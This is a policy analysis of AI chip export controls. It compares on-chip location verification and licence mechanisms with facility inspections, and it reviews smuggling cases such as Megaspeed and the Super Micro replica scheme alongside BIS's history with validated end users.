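Advocates of on-chip mechanisms start from a weakness of all facility-based conditions, which is that they bind a company but its chips can be moved elsewhere. In the invented case of Marsa Cloud, the company's promises could not affect the 512 chips that its manager sold to a broker, but a safeguard inside those chips would have travelled with them to China.

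In October 2024 this argument mattered in practice only if such safeguards existed or chipmakers could soon build them. Officials may well have doubted that either was true, but this is an inference, based partly on the questions BIS asked chipmakers in October 2023.

### Why put the safeguard in the chip

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) presents on-chip mechanisms as a way to relax export controls as well as enforce them. CNAS argued that controls had to be very broad to work, but that broad controls hurt American chipmakers, encouraged other countries to build supply chains without those companies, and risked alienating partners. They were also hard to enforce, and smuggling had already begun. If a chip could prevent or limit use by an unauthorised owner, Washington could drop some restrictions on whole countries and concentrate on particular users.

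Honest operators might benefit too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips that accurately report their location would let owners show they had not diverted the hardware. A data center in Abu Dhabi could then give officials daily evidence instead of waiting for them to visit.

Advocates also distrust inspections, because the operator controls most of what an inspector sees. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Even with the right stickers, such replicas could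 not produce a signature from a working chip.

Some on-chip mechanisms can do more than others once a chip has been smuggled. The renewable licence keys that CNAS proposed, which it called operating licences, are the stronger kind. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. The security module that enforced the licence would also block a chip whose built-in software was out of date.

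Location verification does less, because it needs a chip that is switched on and connected to a network, and a smuggler can keep the chip from responding. The check therefore mostly monitors the chips that are supposed to be in Abu Dhabi, and a missing response is the warning sign. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests strengthening the check with a chip that could disable itself when nobody can verify where it is, much as some printers reject cartridges from another region. A milder version, which IAPS takes from a working paper by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, would only slow the chip's links to other chips.

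### How location verification works

Satellite navigation is the obvious way to find a chip, but it suits data centers badly. The signals often cannot get through the walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. Most proposals measure the delay of a message instead:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, which the chip uses to sign messages but never reveals.
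2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against a record of the chip's identity.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random so that the operator cannot prepare an answer in advance. The signature stops an ordinary computer near the server from answering in the chip's place.

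The conversion relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message travels both ways, so:

greatest distance = (time there and back ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, because the formula counts the time the chip takes to sign, and any detour on the way, as distance. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate, so these delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer.

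For a server in Abu Dhabi, a limit of 1,000 kilometres excludes China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. It does not exclude southern Iran, although Iran is also in Country Group D:5. Excluding the Iranian mainland would require the answer to arrive within about 2 milliseconds, so the landmark would need a very good connection to the data center.

IAPS worked through two cases, using a landmark in Osaka and real delays between data centers. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and in the second, it resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The last column of the table shows the limit if the message traveled at the full speed of light, for example by radio or laser.

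| Location of the chip | Time there and back | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at full light speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the signals travel by fibre, the Tokyo chip cannot be in China. It could in theory be in North Korea, but IAPS considered this extremely unlikely because the country's internet connections are so poor. The Shanghai chip could be in China or in many other places, so officials would have a reason to investigate.

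The last column shows the drawback of a stricter limit. No message can travel faster than light, so nobody could beat a limit based on light's full speed. But parts of China are within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, so the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the test. IAPS tried the stricter limit on real delays and thought it might leave more than half of compliant chips unverified.

A fast answer is good evidence that a chip is near the server, but a chip that answers slowly may be near or far. IAPS found that a message between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds round trip, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A rule that automatically disabled any chip with a slow connection would punish many owners who had done nothing wrong.

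### What the check misses

The signature identifies the chip but not the person using it, so the check helps against diversion but does very little against remote access. It also can't show what a tenant is training or whether an employee is copying model weights.

Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so a theft on the way to the data center would go unnoticed until somebody missed the chip. A broken chip would not respond either. Officials would need a register of where each chip should be, and a rule requiring owners to explain any that stop responding.

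### How an operator could cheat

Adding delay is easy, and IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers used it to shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. But that attack works against systems that try to pinpoint a machine. If the owner has to show that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Abu Dhabi, extra delay only makes the chip fail the check.

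A cheat might instead try to shorten the delay by renting "dark fibre", which is cable that carries no other traffic. IAPS estimated that a private line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. This could defeat a system that assumes ordinary internet delays, but not the formula above, because signals in dark fibre still travel no faster than 200 kilometres per millisecond. Very short distances remain a problem. Kaliningrad and Gdansk are only about 100 kilometres apart, so a chip in one could easily pass as being in the other.

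The landmark servers can also be attacked. IAPS reports a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could move a machine's apparent position by about 700 kilometres, so it would be unwise to rely on landmarks in countries whose governments want the check to fail.

The most serious attack is to steal the chip's key. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Abu Dhabi and send the chip to China. The device would answer on time with a valid signature, so the swap could go unnoticed until someone inspected the rack. Extracting a key from a well-protected chip is difficult, but a data center operator has the chip and can work on it for months.

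### What was ready in 2024

CNAS wrote in January 2024 that much of the necessary technology was already in wide use. Apple used on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone, and Google used them to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centers. Leading AI chips had many of the same features.

But companies had mostly designed these features for owners who wanted them to work. CNAS warned that the commercial versions would not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and said they needed hardening before anyone relied on them for export control. It estimated that this would take leading chipmakers at least 18 months of serious work, and perhaps four years. A company that began when the report came out would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028.

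CNAS thought the government could begin sooner. It proposed putting an early version of the operating licence on exported chips through a firmware update, which changes a chip's built-in software without changing its circuits. This would have been an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would have been chips that show permanent signs of tampering, for use where inspectors could occasionally examine them, followed by chips that resist tampering altogether.

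IAPS was more optimistic about the simpler task of checking a chip's location. In 2024 it judged that a software-only system was feasible in the near future and that existing NVIDIA and AMD chips could probably run it after a firmware update. It estimated that a few dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

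That figure looks low. IAPS estimated that each server would cost up to $3,000 to set up and up to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 36 servers would cost $810,000 over three years, leaving less than $200,000 for writing the software, securing it and dealing with chips that failed. Avellar and Grunewald later estimated up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which NVIDIA could still easily have afforded.

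Unfinished design was a bigger obstacle than cost, and in October 2024 nobody had a finished product that BIS could have ordered. IAPS had tested its calculations on delays between data centers, not on AI chips. It said a viable system still needed answers on who would run the checks, where the keys would come from, and exactly how chips and servers would prove their identities to each other.

The level of security the system needed depended on the operator. IAPS, borrowing categories from CNAS, distinguished attackers who badly want to avoid getting caught from those who don't care. It thought an imperfect check would probably deter companies that cheat in secret, since they would constantly have to keep their false locations consistent. A large Gulf operator that needs American chips every year has a lot to lose from one suspicious answer. A weak check would therefore have worked better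 on the companies BIS planned to approve than on a smuggler with no business to protect.

### Objections from chipmakers

Chipmakers' most familiar complaint is about *back doors*, hidden ways into a system that bypass its owner's security. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer argued that building back doors or kill switches into chips would help hackers.

CNAS had already argued that on-chip mechanisms needed neither back doors nor secret monitoring, because the chip's owner would take part knowingly and could prove a fact about the chip without revealing sensitive data. IAPS likewise described location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others could check.

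This answer works well for location verification, since the owner knows about the check and it reveals little beyond a rough position. It is much less convincing for operating licences. Whoever renews the licences can stop the chips, and an intruder who took over the renewal system might be able to shut down many data centers at once. A foreign government could reasonably object to a hospital or a bank depending on chips that need Washington's continued consent, even if nothing about the arrangement was secret.

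Chipmakers have also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

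Foster has an interest in the bill, and NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. But by then NVIDIA was already selling something similar.

### NVIDIA's software

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald report that NVIDIA's location technology measures delays to servers that NVIDIA runs, as IAPS had proposed. They also report that it was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200.

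Customers could initially choose whether to use the tool, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require customers outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use it. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the software can track processors for US government audits.

The requirement combines both kinds of safeguard, because the chip helps report its location and the operator must run the software as a condition of buying the chip. It also leaves enforcement to a company that makes money from every sale. NVIDIA has not said publicly how well the tool would resist an operator trying to deceive it.

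### What independent tests have shown

Public tests are few and small. Avellar and Grunewald write that a "rudimentary" version of delay-based verification has worked on H100s, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration on those chips. Neither source describes a trial in which skilled attackers spent months trying to defeat the system.

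In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the keys that location checks rely on. They propose identifying each chip by measurable hardware traits instead. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. A government would need far more evidence before using the method to accuse a company of smuggling, because a system that monitors hundreds of thousands of chips will produce many false alarms even if its error rate is low.

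Chip engineers are similarly cautious. One quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* said that signed delay measurements could show "to a limited degree" that a chip was in North America rather than northeast Asia. That would often be enough for export control.

### The Chip Security Act

The executive branch has encouraged location verification without requiring it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring it for advanced chips. BIS did not require it in January 2026 for H200-class chips going to China, or in July for approved companies in the UAE.

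Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that covered chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

The security mechanism that the Chip Security Act would require need not be in the chip. The committee's text also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and could satisfy the law with inspections alone. That would extend the 2024 approach to many more data centers without changing any chips.

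Rehman's main complaint is that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the original bill. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027, more than three years after the Data Center VEU program began.

Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for it and two related bills. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the bills' supporters needed, and congressional leaders were expected to release the final text within days.

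Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the committee's text does not guarantee that. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate advanced chips, which is close to what CNAS proposed in 2024.

### Whether more was possible in 2024

Later progress suggests that BIS could have asked for a basic location check sooner. Six years before the Data Center VEU rule, APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) described a system for verifying a server's location by measuring network delays. BIS knew of the method by January 2025 at the latest, when it suggested a simple version to national applicants. The H100 demonstrations are stronger evidence, because the H100 was already on sale in 2024 and was among the chips covered by Microsoft's first UAE licences. The missing pieces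 were mainly software, servers and someone to run them.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a delay-based system would take about a year to put in place. If BIS had announced in October 2024 that chips shipped to approved data centers from the end of 2025 must support such a system, chipmakers would have had slightly more than a year to prepare. NVIDIA announced its own tool 14 months after the Data Center VEU rule, without being legally required to.

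There are reasons not to give this evidence too much weight. Grunewald works at IAPS, which has argued for location verification since 2024. The estimate of a year dates from 2026, when others had already built a prototype. NVIDIA announced its tool after months of pressure from Congress. A product that customers can decline may also be much easier to build than one that officials could rely on when deciding whether to cancel a licence.

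The case is much weaker for chips that can limit their own use. CNAS estimated that hardened versions would take until at least mid-2025 and possibly until 2028, and researchers were still looking for ways to deal with key theft in 2026. Officials who wanted to supply chips to the Gulf in 2024 could not have relied on operating licences to stop a determined operator. They could have started the work by offering chipmakers easier access to foreign markets in return for specified security features, as CNAS had recommended that January.

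### Using both

Few supporters of on-chip mechanisms want them to replace inspections. A chip that shows permanent signs of tampering is useful only if someone inspects it, and CNAS wrote that the government would still need to track who owned the chips and inspect some of them for tampering.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend arranging the checks by cost. Delay measurements would run all the time, video tours of the data center would occasionally confirm the results, and inspectors would travel only to high-risk sites or when something looked wrong. The inspectors could compare serial numbers and then have a sample of running chips sign a message, which would expose a rack of replicas.

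At Marsa, 512 chips would have stopped responding in October. Officials could have asked for an explanation in November and sent an inspector before Christmas, instead of discovering the loss in April. They still would not have recovered the chips, but they could have suspended Marsa's approval before it ordered more.

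## Can inspections and reports detect diverted chips?

Supporters of facility-based conditions expect reports and inspections to reveal missing chips soon enough to matter. Advocates of on-chip mechanisms think a dishonest operator can hide the diversion for too long. BIS has probably never approved a site under the Data Center VEU program, so the program offers no evidence either way. The closest precedent is General VEU, the older program for companies in China and India. The other main evidence comes from investigations of AI chip smuggling, but most of them concern buyers that BIS is not known to have vetted.

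### The dispute over visits to Chinese factories

BIS created General VEU in June 2007 and approved five companies in China that October. Three of them could receive equipment or materials for making chips. The companies had agreed to admit US officials, but the Chinese government had not agreed to the visits. That month, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. China also asked BIS not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for the visits.

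The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this history in *Export Controls* (2008). Officials approved the five companies without visiting them first because they already knew the companies from earlier licences. By September 2008, BIS had requested one visit under a 2004 agreement on checking licensed goods, and the two governments had postponed it.

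BIS was not ready to inspect anyway, because it had no procedure for the visits. It had drafted a procedure for choosing sites, but the other departments had not agreed to it. BIS's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she was unaware of any procedure for the visits. The Commerce Department replied that it could use its general procedures for checking licensed goods. GAO disagreed because those procedures establish only whether an item is being used as the licence states, and a VEU review has to cover more.

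BIS reviewed each company on paper every six months, using the company's own reports, public data and intelligence, to identify companies worth visiting. The reports in the 2024 data center program have much the same purpose, so they too lose most of their value if officials cannot inspect the sites.

GAO recommended suspending the program until the visits were settled. In December 2008 a Commerce official told The Washington Times (2008) that the program would "either be fixed or ended before Jan. 20". According to GAO, the two governments reached an agreement in January 2009 and BIS began its visits. GAO then closed its recommendations as implemented. The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* suggests that the agreement revived a program close to collapse. BIS approved another Chinese company in April 2009 and the first Indian company in July.

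US officials could not inspect the Chinese sites for roughly the first year and a half, but they could after that. The agreement is classified, and GAO did not report how many visits BIS made, whether they were unannounced, or what BIS found. The later record of General VEU therefore shows that visits were possible but does not show whether they worked.

A chip factory is also not a very good model for a data center, because an ordinary truck can carry a server away. Chipmaking machines are large and hard to move without specialists, and a factory that lost one would probably struggle to keep producing.

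The early dispute may still have influenced the 2024 rule. BIS excluded China and the other arms-embargoed countries from the data center program and asked host governments for assurances. Both measures would reduce the risk of a government blocking inspectors. Officials did not cite the dispute as a reason, so this is an inference.

### Why BIS removed companies in 2024 and 2025

BIS has since removed several companies from General VEU. Nothing it has published suggests that it caught them diverting goods, so the removals are not useful evidence about inspections.

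On 2 December 2024, two months after creating Data Center VEU, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three companies from the VEU program in the same rule that added 140 entries to the Entity List. In the summary of *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), BIS linked the listed companies to advanced chipmaking in China or to the policy of military-civil fusion, but gave no reason for the three VEU removals. They were probably part of the same tightening of policy, though one of the three companies may have had a compliance problem.

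The reasons for the next removals are better documented. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean makers of memory chips, and a former Intel plant in Dalian from its validated end-user program. The bureau's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) does not allege that any of them broke the rules.

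In its public announcement, BIS called the program a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies equip factories in China without licences, which no American-owned factory could do, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole'*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the program had put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. The program dates from the Bush administration, although BIS widened Samsung's and SK hynix's approvals under Biden.

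BIS also said it would license the plants to keep running but not to expand or upgrade. It would be unlikely to promise that to companies it suspected of diverting equipment. The decision was a change of policy and is very weak evidence about verification. But operators can see from it that they can lose an approval without doing anything wrong, which gives them less reason to spend heavily on compliance.

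BIS's notice named Intel as the owner of the Dalian plant, but Export Compliance Daily points out that SK hynix had bought the plant earlier that year. This could mean that BIS was not keeping close track of approved sites, though it may simply have repeated the name on its list.

### How much BIS can inspect

The removals also show how much licensing work VEU approvals had saved. BIS expected them to bring 1,000 more licence applications a year from the three plants, five times as many as it had expected from the whole 2023 chip rule. Officials had once hoped such savings would free staff to watch less familiar buyers. In 2008 the director of BIS's technology evaluation office told GAO it was unclear whether they would, since applications kept rising and the savings might only help staff keep up with them.

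BIS can require more checks than it can carry out. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, it approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required BIS to check the goods after delivery. That is about 150 checks a year for one category of goods in one country. GAO wrote that the checks BIS made "remain limited". The Commerce Department would not let GAO publish the number of checks made, arguing that this would help violators.

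BIS still has few people to look for diverted chips. Its roughly 175 enforcement agents cover all controlled goods, and in July 2026 it mentioned one export control officer in the UAE. Since then it has required licences for AI chips in five more countries, so its staff will have more buyers to check.

A full count of a large data center would take a long time. A company with 136,000 chips in servers of eight has 17,000 servers, and one inspector checking a server every minute would need 35 eight-hour days. But inspectors don't need a full count. Suppose they had visited the invented company Marsa Cloud in November with the serial numbers of all 1,250 servers, 64 of which were missing, and picked 60 at random:

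chance that all 60 are present ≈ (1,186 ÷ 1,250)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04

Inspectors would have had about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one server missing after an hour's work. They would have needed a reliable list of serial numbers, which the 2024 rule did not require, and a way to tell that each server was genuine. These problems are much easier to solve than a shortage of staff.

### Estimates of AI chip smuggling

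Smugglers have clearly moved AI chips worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars to China, but the public estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 |
| Financial Times estimate of chips smuggled to China | Over $1 billion | April to July 2025 |
| US indictment of Super Micro employees | $2.5 billion | One alleged scheme |

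The first figure comes from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. It covers 50 shipments, worth about $268,000 each on average. Based on reported purchase totals, the Singapore company Megaspeed has paid roughly $34,000 per NVIDIA chip. At that price, the average shipment held about eight chips, or one server. The first figure is a minimum because it covers only shipments that C4ADS could identify.

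Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites the other two figures. The Financial Times estimate covers the months after the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier rules. At $34,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 29,000 chips, or fewer if smuggled chips cost more, as they may well have. Prosecutors have alleged the $2.5 billion figure but have not yet proved it.

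None of these figures shows how often inspected data centers lose chips. Calculating that rate requires the number of chips sent to inspected sites and the number of those that later disappeared, and no public source gives either.

### The largest prosecutions

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The departments also reported that financial penalties across all export control cases were 18 times higher than under Biden. Higher penalties may deter some companies, but they do not measure how much smuggling officials detect.

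The Super Micro case raises the most doubt about inspections because the alleged scheme used replica servers. These would have defeated the sampling method above if inspectors had read only the labels. The alleged scheme also involved insiders at the supplier, and comparing a supplier's figures with the operator's works much less well if people at both companies are colluding.

Smugglers have also misdeclared shipments or used shell companies in some cases, and in others removed the AI chips from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. A second visit or a continuous check might reveal such a removal, but a single inspection could not.

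Prosecutors in Singapore charged two executives of Aperia Cloud Services with fraud. They allege that the men falsely told the server makers Dell and Super Micro that the goods would go only to the authorised users. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that the servers went to Malaysia and might have contained NVIDIA chips. Prosecutors also charged a third man under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act.

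The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip, not an inspection or a report from a supplier. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) adds that the minister K. Shanmugam did not link the servers to any Chinese buyer. NVIDIA had reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers bought from them, which suggests that the sellers did not already know.

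### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. From 2023, it bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of NVIDIA hardware, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). It allegedly bought far more chips than its data centers held, and some allegedly went to China.

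Bloomberg compared trade documents and company data with Megaspeed's data centers in December 2025. It found a mismatch but no clear evidence that chips had gone to China, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. Epoch AI puts the apparent gap at the Malaysian sites at tens of thousands of chips. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage or in data centers that reporters did not know about.

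BIS had opened an investigation earlier, in 2024, and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the U.S. Department of Justice identifies as the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither BIS nor the Justice Department has published what the agents found at the site.

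NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month. It has stressed that it did so voluntarily, since BIS had not put the company on the Entity List or sent NVIDIA an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records on the case, including a list of all such letters since January 2025. If officials gave NVIDIA no formal warning, the company could lawfully have kept supplying a buyer that BIS was already investigating.

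NVIDIA told The New York Times in October 2025 that its own staff had visited Megaspeed several times, most recently that week, and had found no evidence of diversion. In World Trade Scanner's reprint, *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a spokesman describes Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud with no Chinese shareholders. NVIDIA later said all the chips were accounted for on site. If Bloomberg's comparison is right, NVIDIA's staff missed a very large gap.

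There are reasons to want a more independent inspector. NVIDIA had earned billions of dollars from these sales, and senators have questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The two are not related.

Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US law seriously and has cooperated with BIS's inspections. Cheong (2026) reports in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to count its chips and review its compliance. Singapore was still investigating the company at the end of October, but Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of offences by Alice Huang relating to Megaspeed.

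Megaspeed's leadership and ownership are hard to establish. Cheong writes that Alice Huang left the company in November 2023, 19 months before US agents interviewed her as its chief executive. Megaspeed was previously part of a Chinese gaming business with ties to state-backed investors. C4ADS thinks its ultimate owners may still have links to China, but NVIDIA disputes this. Ownership matters because the 2023 chip rule required a licence for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, even one based in Singapore.

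More evidence came out in 2026, though none of it settles the main allegation:

- Early in the year, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found empty server racks and no AI chips, according to Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*.
- Megaspeed imported another $787 million of NVIDIA chips after NVIDIA had cut it off, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports from Bloomberg's research. The chips may have come from server makers or resellers that already had them.
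- Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.
- The United States put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist. The company hosting its servers then cut ties, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

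On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang told House investigators in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to a Democratic congressman, Huang accepted by the end of the interview that someone had diverted some NVIDIA chips there. Two days later, he told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Neither admission was specifically about Megaspeed.

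### Whether these cases count against facility-based conditions

BIS is not known to have approved any of these buyers' data centers. When Megaspeed was buying most of its chips, BIS did not require licences for local companies in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, so Megaspeed had no reason to apply for VEU status. Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days of the company's creation. The four-department committee that reviews VEU applications would surely have taken longer and asked who owned the company, though it might still have struggled to identify the owners.

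The Megaspeed case offers some support for facility-based reports. Tom's Hardware writes that US officials noticed a mismatch between the company's imports and the size of its data centers. The twice-yearly reports under the 2024 rule would have allowed a similar comparison. A company could have hidden the gap with a false inventory, but officials could have checked the inventory against the building's size and electricity use.

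The methods of deception are more worrying, since they would work at an approved site too. A dishonest manager in Abu Dhabi could buy replicas as easily as one in Malaysia, but the manager in Abu Dhabi would expect more inspections, and the company would be risking its future supply of chips.

No approved data center in the Gulf is publicly known to have lost chips. This is only slightly reassuring, because the largest approvals there date from November 2025, which has left little time to detect a problem, and BIS does not publish what it finds at such sites.

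### What location verification would probably have caught

Location verification would have helped in most of these cases, but only if chipmakers had already installed it, sellers had recorded where each chip belonged, and someone had followed up when a chip stopped responding, and none of this was in place when the chips went missing.

| Case | Buyer | Would a location check probably have caught it? |
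| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | Pass-through company | Yes. The replicas could not have signed an answer |
| Aperia | Cloud company, not known to have BIS approval | It would have shown whether the servers were still in Malaysia |
| Shipments traced by C4ADS | Intermediaries in three countries | Yes from Malaysia, less certainly from Vietnam |
| Megaspeed | Cloud company that NVIDIA had approved | It would have exposed a gap but not where the missing chips were |
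| Shanghai data center | Two Chinese companies | Yes, if the seller had recorded a location for the chips |

In the clearest case, Super Micro, the smugglers would have had to extract the keys from a very large number of chips to keep the scheme going.

The Vietnamese shipments are harder to verify because Hanoi is only about 870 kilometres from Hong Kong. A chip that answers a server in Hanoi within 10 milliseconds could in theory be in either city. An honest owner in Hanoi would need a much faster connection to prove that a chip had not crossed the border. In Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres from Hong Kong, a 10-millisecond response would be enough to rule out Hong Kong.

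Small resellers also make diversion harder to detect. C4ADS found that sellers had bundled restricted chips into larger contracts and routed them through companies without credentials. A chip that is resold several times before anyone switches it on may have no reliable recorded location, so nobody would notice if it failed to report. To prevent this, someone would have to update the record at every resale.

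A location check could have shown within days how many of Megaspeed's chips were running in Southeast Asia, a question that reporters and officials spent more than a year on. If 136,000 chips should have responded and only 90,000 did, NVIDIA could have stopped selling to Megaspeed immediately. But Megaspeed could have claimed, perhaps truthfully, that the other 46,000 were in crates waiting for a data center, so someone would still have had to visit the warehouse to check.

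## Who uses the computing power at an approved site?

Chinese companies may be using many of the chips that Megaspeed bought, even if every chip is still in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in the region, including some in Malaysia. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes these sales only as suspected.

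A location check would not flag such an arrangement, which was generally legal until November 2026. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed instead concerns the possible diversion of the chips themselves.

Megaspeed is the best-known case but probably not the only one. BIS cited reports as early as October 2023 that Chinese companies were using foreign data centers. In November 2026 it set a deadline for data centers that already had large Chinese customers, which suggests that some did.

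### Why renting a chip was not an export

In October 2008 an enquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS replied on 13 January 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security 2009). Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

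BIS also considered who would be responsible if a foreign customer took the results of its computing out of the country. The provider would not normally be the exporter, since the customer received the main benefit. The customer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. BIS was discussing stored data and program output, but the same reasoning seems to cover a model that a Chinese developer trained on a rented American server and then downloaded.

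Under the opinion, an American provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not ignore obvious signs. But the enquirer had told BIS that providers could not see what programs their customers ran, and a provider in that position will rarely have such knowledge.

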